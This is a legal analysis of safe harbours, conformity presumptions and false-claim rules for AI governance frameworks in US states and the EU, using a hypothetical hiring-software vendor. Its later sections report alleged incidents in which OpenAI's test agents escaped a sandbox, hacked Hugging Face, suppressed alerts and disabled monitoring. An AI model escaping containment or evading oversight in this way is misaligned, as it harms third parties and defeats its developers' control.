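The case for safe harbours based on frameworks is that companies underinvest in managing AI risk because the cost is certain and the legal benefit is vague. A defence would make the benefit definite, so more companies would adopt a framework. The argument also depends on those companies following the framework, on this reducing harm, and on the harm avoided being worth more than what injured people lose when a defence defeats their claims. If any one of these steps is wrong, the argument fails, even if the others are right.

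A legal defence gives companies an incentive to adopt a governance programme, but its strength depends heavily on the costs and risks involved. Suppose a company faces a 2% chance each year of harm that would cost it $5 million in damages, an expected cost of $100,000 a year. A governance programme costs $50,000 a year and cuts the risk by a quarter. Without the defence, the programme saves only $25,000 a year in expected damages, so the company doesn't adopt it. If the defence is available to companies with the programme and works half the time, expected damages fall from $100,000 to $37,500. The programme then saves $62,500 a year, and the company adopts it.

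In the same example, the incentive leaves society worse off, because the programme prevents $25,000 of harm a year and costs $50,000. Injured people, who would have recovered all their losses without the safe harbour, now bear $37,500 themselves. Where courts make companies pay for all the harm they cause, companies already have a reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost, so a safe harbour mostly adds precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent.

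Supporters can reply that lawsuits alone give companies too little reason to take care. An applicant rejected by biased software usually never learns why, so the company's expected damages are far below the harm, and it skips worthwhile precautions. This is probably true of hiring software, but it also makes a legal defence worth less to the company, since a company that is rarely sued has little use for one. The incentive is therefore weakest where it is most needed. Safe harbours might work best where lawsuits are common enough to worry companies but so unpredictable that good conduct doesn't reliably reduce them. Data-breach litigation arguably fits that description better than AI discrimination does.

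Vagueness further weakens the incentive, because a company will not spend much to earn a defence if its lawyers cannot say whether it qualifies. Critics of Ohio's law complained that it did not explain how to show that a programme "reasonably conforms", even though it lists documents such as Special Publication 800-171, which has 110 requirements. The AI RMF would be harder for a judge to apply. Legislators could reduce the problem by naming particular subcategories or a stricter profile, such as Berkeley's, or by having the attorney general publish examples. However, a clearer condition is also easier to satisfy on paper, which strengthens the objection about paper compliance.

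Statutes try to exclude companies that write a policy and ignore it. Ohio requires a business to comply with its own programme, and Crowell & Moring warn that gaps in implementation or "paper" compliance will forfeit the protection. These rules do not exclude a company that follows the AI RMF conscientiously and then accepts the bias it finds. Utah's exception for companies that ignored a known threat is the best model for dealing with this. An AI law could borrow it by denying the defence for any harm that the company's own tests had revealed. Such a rule might discourage testing, so the law would also have to make testing a condition of the defence.

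The strongest objection to these defences is that they take remedies away from people who never agreed to give them up. When a full defence like Ohio's succeeds, the victim of the breach recovers nothing on that claim, even though she is harmed as much as if the company had been careless. Ron DeSantis, Florida's governor, vetoed his state's breach bill in 2024 partly for this reason, arguing that it would reward companies for doing the minimum and could leave consumers without adequate recourse. One answer is that many breach victims already recover very little, and less than their lawyers do. Another is to follow Connecticut and bar only punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company rather than compensate the victim. Colorado's version took no remedies from private plaintiffs, since it applied only to actions by the attorney general.

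All of these arguments assume that following a framework reduces harm, and there is very little evidence that it does. NIST has not yet evaluated the AI RMF's effectiveness. The cybersecurity safe harbours are older, but nobody seems to have established whether Ohio's law has reduced breaches at companies there. A legislature can reasonably recommend a framework without proof that it works, because the recommendation does little harm if the framework turns out to be useless. Taking away someone's legal claim because a company followed the framework is more serious and needs better evidence. An expiry date would help, because legislators would have to look at the results before renewing the law.

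On present evidence, only the modest safe harbours are defensible. One example is a rule that lowers the state's penalties for a company that tested its system, found a fault, reported it and fixed it. This conduct clearly helps people, and its benefit does not depend on NIST's guidance.

### Tarnbrook in Colorado and Texas

If Colorado's 2024 act had taken effect, Tarnbrook would have been a developer of a high-risk system, because employers use its rankings to decide whom to interview. It would not have qualified for the presumption, because the act required developers to tell customers before a sale how they had evaluated the system for discrimination, and Tarnbrook has not done that evaluation. It could have earned the presumption by completing the evaluation and the other paperwork, without reference to any framework.

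Publishing statement B, "We follow the NIST AI RMF", could also have been a violation of the act in itself. The act required developers to publish a summary of how they managed the risk of discrimination and to keep it accurate. If Tarnbrook had used statement B as its summary, the summary would have been inaccurate, because Tarnbrook had not carried out the framework's bias evaluation.

If Tarnbrook had then reviewed its software, found the penalty for employment gaps and removed it, it would have met the first half of the affirmative defence but not the second. Read literally, the text required compliance with both documents. Tarnbrook has not finished implementing the AI RMF's 72 subcategories, and its ISO/IEC 42001 management system covers only part of the company, leaving out the people who build the rankings. Tarnbrook would also have had to report the discrimination to the attorney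 general and its customers within 90 days.

From 2027, neither statement B nor statement C gives Tarnbrook a defence in Colorado. The company must document the software's known limitations, but it has not looked for them, and this rule gives it an incentive not to. If women the software screened out sue under the state's discrimination law, the new act divides liability between Tarnbrook and the employer according to fault, and a contract cannot make one pay for the other's discrimination. A court will probably assign Tarnbrook a large share of the fault because it has not tested the software.

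Tarnbrook hardly needs a defence in Texas. Its penalty for employment gaps hurts women, but nobody at the company intended that, and the act prohibits only intentional discrimination. Tarnbrook would need a defence if a customer asked it to screen out women who might take maternity leave and an engineer increased the penalty to do so. If another employee reported this, Tarnbrook would have discovered the violation through feedback and could use the safe harbour without mentioning NIST. If an internal review found the violation, Tarnbrook would have to prove that it "substantially complies" with a recognised framework. Its unfinished assessment probably does not show this, and Tarnbrook would have to give the document to the attorney general to argue that it does.

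## Presumption of conformity and codes of practice in European law

Colorado and Texas attached legal defences to frameworks that NIST and ISO had written for other purposes, whereas the European Union passes legal requirements first and then commissions technical standards to fit them. A product that meets one of these harmonised standards gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU has regulated toys, machinery and many other products this way since 1985, and Article 40 of its 2024 AI Act extends this model to AI.

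### From request to presumption

The Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 10, for example, requires the provider (the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name) to examine its data for bias that could lead to discrimination. It doesn't specify which test to run or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Standards are supposed to supply that detail.

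The European Commission starts the process by sending a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of Europe's national standards bodies. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the request makes clear which legal requirements the standards should aim to cover. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and the Commission explains that they apply through their national standards body. The Commission does not write the text, but slides published by the Council of the EU show that the Commission's AI Office takes part in the working groups and keeps assessing whether the drafts meet the request. The national bodies comment and vote on a draft before CEN and CENELEC adopt it.

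Under Article 40, an adopted standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it, found it satisfactory and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations", in the words of Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*, an online copy of the provision. An annex to each cited standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act.

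A provider can choose not to follow the standard and prove in another way that its system meets the Act. A provider that does follow the standard needs no certificate, because the presumption depends only on meeting the standard. For hiring software, the provider judges this itself. It runs an internal assessment, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The first outsider to check whether a hiring vendor met the standard may therefore be an official investigating a complaint. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the provider has applied harmonised standards, so for their makers the standards save money as well as the work of proving conformity another way.

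### How an authority can overcome the presumption

Suppose Tarnbrook says that it has met a future harmonised standard on bias, but a national market surveillance authority, which polices products after sale, suspects that the software disadvantages women. The authority can demand Tarnbrook's records. If they show that Tarnbrook skipped a test the standard requires, the presumption of conformity does not apply. The presumption also does not cover the disputed part of Article 10 if the annex does not match a clause of the standard to it.

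A provider can follow a harmonised standard in full and still sell a discriminatory product. An authority can then test the software and prove that it breaks the Act. The Act requires an authority that reports a violation to indicate whether shortcomings in a harmonised standard caused the violation. Any member state, or the European Parliament, can also object formally to a standard, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the standard's citation in the Official Journal. Even if a system complies with the Act, an authority that finds it dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights can order the provider to deal with the risk.

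In practice the presumption probably helps more than this list suggests. Tarnbrook would otherwise have to persuade an official that its own method of testing for bias satisfies Article 10. If it followed a standard, the official would have to explain why a method that the Commission reviewed and published was not enough, and few authorities will want to argue that without strong test results.

### Private documents as EU law

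A case about a youth centre in Dublin allowed the EU Court of Justice to decide what harmonised standards are. The builder, James Elliott Construction, had used crushed rock from Irish Asphalt under the floors. Pyrite in the rock swelled and cracked the building, and the builder spent about €1.55 million on repairs. It sued Irish Asphalt, and the dispute depended partly on an Irish standard that copied a harmonised European one. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret a document written by a private body.

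In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because such a standard is part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal. CEN wrote the standard, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published the reference. The court found that meeting the standard had legal effects even though manufacturers could prove compliance by other means. The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 are also voluntary, but no comparable EU act gives them legal force.

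In the same judgment, the court held that the presumption did not bind an Irish judge deciding, under the ordinary law of sale, whether the rock was good enough for the buyer. An employer that sued Tarnbrook over poor software could argue the same. A rejected applicant relying on discrimination law probably could too, because the presumption in Article 40 covers only conformity with the AI Act.

*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned public access to harmonised standards. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four of them, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused on copyright grounds. The Court of Justice ruled for the two groups, holding that the standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest favoured disclosure. It reasoned in part that anyone challenging the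 presumption must show that the product fails the standard or that the standard is defective, which requires reading the standard.

The ruling creates a practical difficulty because standards bodies fund their work partly by selling copies. If a European standard reproduces ISO text, ISO has reason to worry about that text becoming free. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act implementation risks* (2024) lists the ruling among the threats to the AI Act's presumption of conformity, along with delays and disputes over alignment with ISO/IEC documents.

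Readers of a finished standard also learn little about how the committee chose its content. Large companies can pay staff to sit on committees for years, which most civil-society groups cannot, and under *James Elliott* the committee members are writing part of EU law. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, has examined how open the work on AI standards is and the range of people involved. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission for more transparency from the bodies that write the standards.

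### One standard so far

The Commission sent its first request for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, lists one cited standard and describes the rest as still in development.

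| Subject | Article of the Act | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286, cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228, a draft sent to national bodies in May 2026 |
| Data and bias | 10 | In development |
| Record-keeping, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | In development |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | In development |
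| Conformity assessment | 43 | In development |

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 (drafted as prEN 18286) on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October through a Commission decision. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, so it concerns how a company runs itself. A vendor could follow it fully and still have no presumption of conformity with the Act's requirements on data, accuracy or human oversight, which are the parts an applicant would notice. The planned risk-management standard, whose draft is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), would deal more directly with the product.

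The original wording of Article 40, passed in 2024, also leaves a gap that affects EN 18286. It gives the presumption for requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty to have a quality management system (Article 17) is in Section 3. Read literally, it gives a company no presumption of conformity for meeting the standard. The EU evidently intends otherwise. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the draft was meant to provide a presumption for Article 17, and a passage in the amended Article 40 refers to a presumption for both sections. The gap is unlikely to matter much, though a company's lawyers should know about it before relying on the standard.

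ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity because the Commission has not cited it. Its content would also be an obstacle. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the scope and the controls to the company, while Article 17 lists what a provider's quality system must contain, including a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for testing and data management, monitoring after sale, and the reporting of serious incidents. Smith explains that "quality" in the European standard means compliance. Some of the procedures overlap, so a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has less left to do. It can also show the certificate to an authority as evidence, which the authority can weigh on its merits.

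A certificate can create a presumption of conformity if legislation provides for it. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a high-risk system certified under an official EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties themselves, citing late standards and slow preparations in the member states that had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The presumption of conformity that EN 18286 supports therefore concerns a duty that does not yet apply to companies.

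The delay makes the people whom the duties protect wait longer for them, 16 months longer in the case of hiring software. It also takes pressure off the standards committees, which have already missed two deadlines. But applying broad requirements with no agreed tests would have favoured companies with large legal departments, and the authorities would have had to invent the tests case by case. The Act lets the Commission avoid another postponement by writing its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate, and these carry the same presumption of conformity.

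### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Article 40 covers these models too, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. The Commission points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead.

Independent experts drafted the Code, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are meant for all developers of general-purpose AI models. The chapter on safety and security is meant for the few whose models pose a systemic risk, the Act's term for the potential to cause large-scale harm.

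Signing the Code is voluntary, but until a harmonised standard exists, it gives a developer a recognised way to demonstrate that it meets the Act. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate means of meeting them. The Commission has said that it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code, and that other developers can expect more requests for information. If a signatory breaks the Act, the Commission must take its commitments under the Code into account when setting the fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

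According to a European Parliament briefing, the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but only the standards can give a presumption of conformity. A developer that follows the Code has a good case that it complies, but the Commission still decides whether that case is sufficient. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the Commission formally assessed the Code as adequate in August 2025 and would look inconsistent if it then fined a company that had done everything in it. Signing the Code proves only that a company promised to follow it, so the Commission will want to see records of what the company did.

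The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, so Meta was free to refuse, but it gave up the easiest way to prove compliance.

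The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It does not appear to have fined anyone in the four months since, which is unsurprising because it must first gather evidence and hear the company. Its most informative publication from this period, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), interprets Commitment 8, under which a developer must decide who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The developer must allocate four responsibilities (oversight of the risk, ownership of it, support and monitoring, and assurance), provide people and money for them, and promote a healthy risk culture.

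The report interprets these provisions as a lawyer would interpret a statute, from their ordinary meaning, context and purpose. It then gives developers a checklist for the four responsibilities, the part it identifies as most in need of clarification. A claim to follow the Code is therefore becoming easier to check than a claim to follow the AI RMF. But the signatories had to commit before they had the checklist, so people can disagree in good faith about what they promised.

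### False claims in European consumer law

The AI Act regulates the systems and models. What companies say about them falls mainly under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's nearest equivalent to Section 5 of the FTC Act. The Directive contains a list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. An authority that proves one of them does not also have to show that it would mislead an average consumer or change anybody's decision. Four of the practices concern conformity claims:

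- claiming to have signed a code of conduct when the trader has not
- displaying a trust mark, quality mark or equivalent without the necessary authorisation
- claiming that a public or other body has endorsed a code when it has not
- claiming that a public or private body has approved a trader or product when it has not, or making such a claim without complying with the terms of the approval.

Unlike a company accused by the FTC, a European trader that makes one of the listed claims cannot argue that its false claim was not material. A chatbot company that falsely told the public it had signed the General-Purpose AI Code would almost certainly be breaking the law, since the Code fits the Directive's broad definition of a code of conduct. The case would be less clear for a developer that had signed only one chapter and advertised that it had "signed the Code". Because that developer is a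 signatory of a kind, an authority might prefer to argue that the statement misleads by omission.

Another provision covers companies that have signed a code. Breaking a commitment in the code is misleading if the company tells consumers that it is bound by the code, the commitment is firm and can be verified, and the average consumer is likely to decide differently as a result. The duty in Commitment 8 to allocate four responsibilities is probably firm enough, because an investigator can ask who holds them, but promoting a "healthy risk culture" probably is not. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a consumer who subscribes to a chatbot may care very little about either commitment.

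A trader cannot defend a misleading statement by showing that it acted in good faith. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency advertised certain hotels as exclusive to it because the hotels had promised this by contract, but the hotels broke their promise. The Court of Justice held that the false statement was a misleading practice even though the agency had taken proper care.

No European court appears to have ruled on a claim about ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI RMF. The closest decision on certificates may be a 2016 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. An online seller had advertised a hair-removal device with the genuine seals "LGA tested Quality" and "LGA tested Safety". The court held that the seller had to summarise the test criteria or say where to find them, because buyers have a real interest in knowing what the tester examined. German courts have also objected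 to the phrase "CE-tested", because it suggests an independent inspection when the manufacturer often applies the CE mark on its own authority. From December 2027, makers of high-risk AI will also be tempted to describe their products this way.

Since 27 September 2026 the Directive's list has banned traders from making an environmental claim about their whole business when the claim concerns only one of its activities. A company that has certified a single factory as green cannot describe the whole firm that way, and proving the breach does not require a customer survey. The ban would fit Tarnbrook's certificate well if it covered claims about AI governance, but legislators have not extended it to them. The same amendments ban sustainability labels that have no proper certification scheme or public authority behind them. The definition of these labels includes social as well as environmental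 characteristics, so a home-made "fair AI" badge might fall under this ban.

All of these rules protect consumers, meaning individuals acting outside their trade or profession. The Directive does not apply when a software vendor addresses an employer. A separate 2006 directive covers misleading advertising to businesses, but it has no list of banned claims, so a challenger must prove that the statement was likely to deceive its audience and either affect what they bought or harm a competitor. National law can go further. France also applies its rules on misleading practices to statements made to businesses, and in Germany a competitor can sue over misleading advertising to business customers. Germany may be where a vendor with a full-scope ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the best chance against a rival with a narrow one.

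### Tarnbrook's European customers

Tarnbrook sells to employers, so the consumer Directive would apply only if it also offered something to individuals, such as a paid service that helps job seekers improve their CVs. Its software is high-risk under the AI Act, and its duties as a provider begin on 2 December 2027.

Statement A, "Our governance is informed by the NIST AI RMF", is true, and European law offers little ground for challenging it. But it has no legal value under the AI Act, because Article 40 does not grant a presumption of conformity for following an American framework.

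Statement B, "We follow the NIST AI RMF", does not fit the list of banned claims well, even on a page for job seekers. The AI RMF has no signatories, and "follow" does not mean that anyone approved the company. A consumer authority would have to use the general test and show that the average reader thought Tarnbrook had done more than it had. An employer could make a similar argument under national law on misleading advertising, and Tarnbrook's unfinished bias evaluation would support it. Repeating the statement to an authority would be riskier, because giving incorrect or misleading information in reply to an official request can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

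Only Statement C, "We are certified to ISO/IEC 42001", might fall under the list. Tarnbrook holds a certificate, but the certifier's terms forbid Tarnbrook to imply that it covers more than the hosting unit. If Tarnbrook put the statement on the page for job seekers beside a description of its ranking model, it would arguably be claiming approval without complying with the terms of that approval, which is unfair in all circumstances. On a page for employers, a claimant would have to prove that the statement was misleading. For either page, the German decision on test seals suggests the easy precaution of printing the certificate's scope next to the claim or linking to it.

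The certificate would not help Tarnbrook comply with Article 17 either, because it does not cover the people who train and test the ranking model. Tarnbrook would do better to apply EN 18286 to those people's work before December 2027 and state that it has done so, naming the standard and the product. That would give it a presumption of conformity for its quality management. It would still have to test the rankings for bias and, until the Commission cites a standard on bias, defend its own choice of test.

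## Laws that hold developers to their own safety frameworks

Outside bodies write the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards. Under laws that California, New York and Illinois passed in 2025 and 2026, large developers of the most capable AI models instead write their own frameworks for preventing catastrophes. The state can penalise a developer for departing from its framework or for misdescribing how well it has complied.

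Some developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily (OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework). California's legislature acknowledged this but found that not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

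The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

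The developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. The first of the ten is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The act names no standard, so a developer could probably satisfy this duty by explaining that it had read the AI RMF and preferred its own methods. But if its framework commits it to following the AI RMF, the act requires it to do so, because it must comply with its own framework.

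A developer can violate SB 53 through its conduct or its statements. If its framework promises outside testing before every release and it releases a model without that testing, it has failed to comply with its framework. If it also tells the public that the testing took place, it has made a materially false statement about its compliance, which the act bans separately. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that admitted skipping the tests would owe a penalty only for failing to follow its framework.

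SB 53's ban on false statements has an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A press officer who sincerely believed that the tests had happened, but asked nobody, would probably not qualify. SB 53 is therefore stricter than Rule 10b-5, which requires at least recklessness, and more lenient than Section 5 of the FTC Act, under which even a reasonable mistake can be deceptive. The exception covers only statements, so a developer that departed from its own framework because it misread it has still broken the act, though the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

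Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the act provides no other remedy against the developer, such as an order to run the missing tests.

The act also has two gaps. First, it bars every frontier developer from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk but penalizes only large developers. Second, a developer that rewrites its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could drop its promise of outside testing on 1 March, release a model without that testing on 2 March and tell the public on 31 March. The attorney general would argue that the version on the website binds the developer until it posts another. That is the better reading of a duty to comply with a published document, but the act does not make it explicit.

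### New York and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and two states have since copied much of it. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The changes brought the act close to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final act omits the outside audits in earlier drafts, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that enforcement will start in January 2027.

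Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The details below come from the engrossed bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), except the penalties, which come from a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

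| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| What the framework must contain | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" them | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
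| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| What a developer satisfies by meeting an accepted federal standard | The incident-reporting rules | The duty to report incidents | The whole act |

All three states leave enforcement to the attorney general, and all three ban misleading statements in nearly identical words, with the same good-faith exception.

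The last row of the table describes another kind of safe harbour. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the federal document instead, and the state treats it as having met its reporting duties to the extent it complies. New York's clause works the same way, except that the developer must send the state copies of its federal reports.

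The Illinois clause is much broader. A developer that meets a designated federal document counts as complying with the entire act, including the parts on frameworks and audits. The federal document qualifies only if it requires independent audits and addresses catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way.

In all three states, a developer that chooses the federal document and then falls short of it violates the state act. Nonbinding federal guidance could therefore become enforceable against a company that declared it intended to meet it. Few conformity claims have such a definite legal effect, and the developer knows that effect before making the claim.

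Lawyers disagree about how well the three acts fit together. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard. The second description is more accurate for frameworks, since one document detailed enough for New York should satisfy all three states, but the deadlines, filings and audits still differ.

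### The first allegation under SB 53

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

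OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It called its framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards for models that were both highly capable at hacking and able to work independently for long periods. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed.

The Midas Project's allegation shows that SB 53 is hardest to apply when a framework's wording is ambiguous. OpenAI wrote its framework, so it is best placed to know what the wording meant, but it also gains from a narrow reading. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 does not settle whether the same approach applies to safety frameworks. The approach would suit a framework that the developer writes alone, although OpenAI could answer that a company should not pay a penalty for breaking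 an unclear rule.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other systems and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment connected to the outside only through an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. By OpenAI's account, they reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, might hold the answers to the test. They broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

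California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. The press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

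In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. It also alleges similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

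OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models robustly and kept its experimental tests under strict control with constant oversight. It had also said that its sandboxes could prevent models from breaking out and causing damage. Bonta's complaint alleges that these statements were misleading, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

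OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents act against instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). These steps may persuade a judge that the company needs less supervision in future, but they do not rebut the charge that its earlier assurances were misleading, just as SecurTest's later certification did not make its earlier claim true.

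The assurance of constant oversight looks most vulnerable, because OpenAI learned about the attack from its victim. The claim of "robust" monitoring is easier to defend as puffery. OpenAI could also argue that a promise of a secure test environment describes its precautions but doesn't guarantee that they will work.

Bonta also uses OpenAI's own accounts of its safety problems as evidence against it, as happened with SolarWinds' scorecards. According to Boone, he cites the company's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later paper finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, so withholding information can be used against a company too.

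### Why SB 53 is not one of the counts

The suit has two claims (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). One relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community, and does not depend on anything OpenAI said. The complaint's title page cites the statutes behind both claims but not SB 53.

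SB 53 would have suited Bonta's case poorly. He would have had to connect OpenAI's assurances to catastrophic risk as the act defines it, or to OpenAI's published framework, and then deal with the good-faith exception. Even if he had won, the act would have given him only a penalty, but he wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money and give up profits. The Unfair Competition Law penalty is only $2,500 per violation, so it takes 400 violations to reach SB 53's $1 million maximum for one. But a court could count a separate violation for each Californian customer OpenAI misled, and the total would soon exceed $1 million.

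SB 53 may still matter to the case, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice and SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws. If the "internal policies" in the complaint include the Preparedness Framework, Bonta could argue that departing from it was unlawful and ask for an injunction, which SB 53 does not provide.

KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack, because the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes this kind of test. The text is a little less clear, because it also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not an escape from its own sandbox.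 The state would still have to prove deception and greater catastrophic risk, so KQED may be right that OpenAI did not have to report the attack, though it is doubtful that the exclusion applies.

Bonta may also be able to enforce some of OpenAI's security commitments as terms of a binding agreement. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI signed the agreement with officials including Bonta when it restructured in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

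California sued OpenAI less than three weeks ago. Eight other states had sued the company in October over ChatGPT's effects on users, but California's complaint is more relevant to safety frameworks because it challenges what OpenAI said about developing its models.

### Promises to the White House

Federal policy relies on promises that no statute enforces. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January. The review scheme in Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, has no statute behind it either. An executive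 order directs federal agencies and can bind a private company only where Congress has authorized the president to do so.

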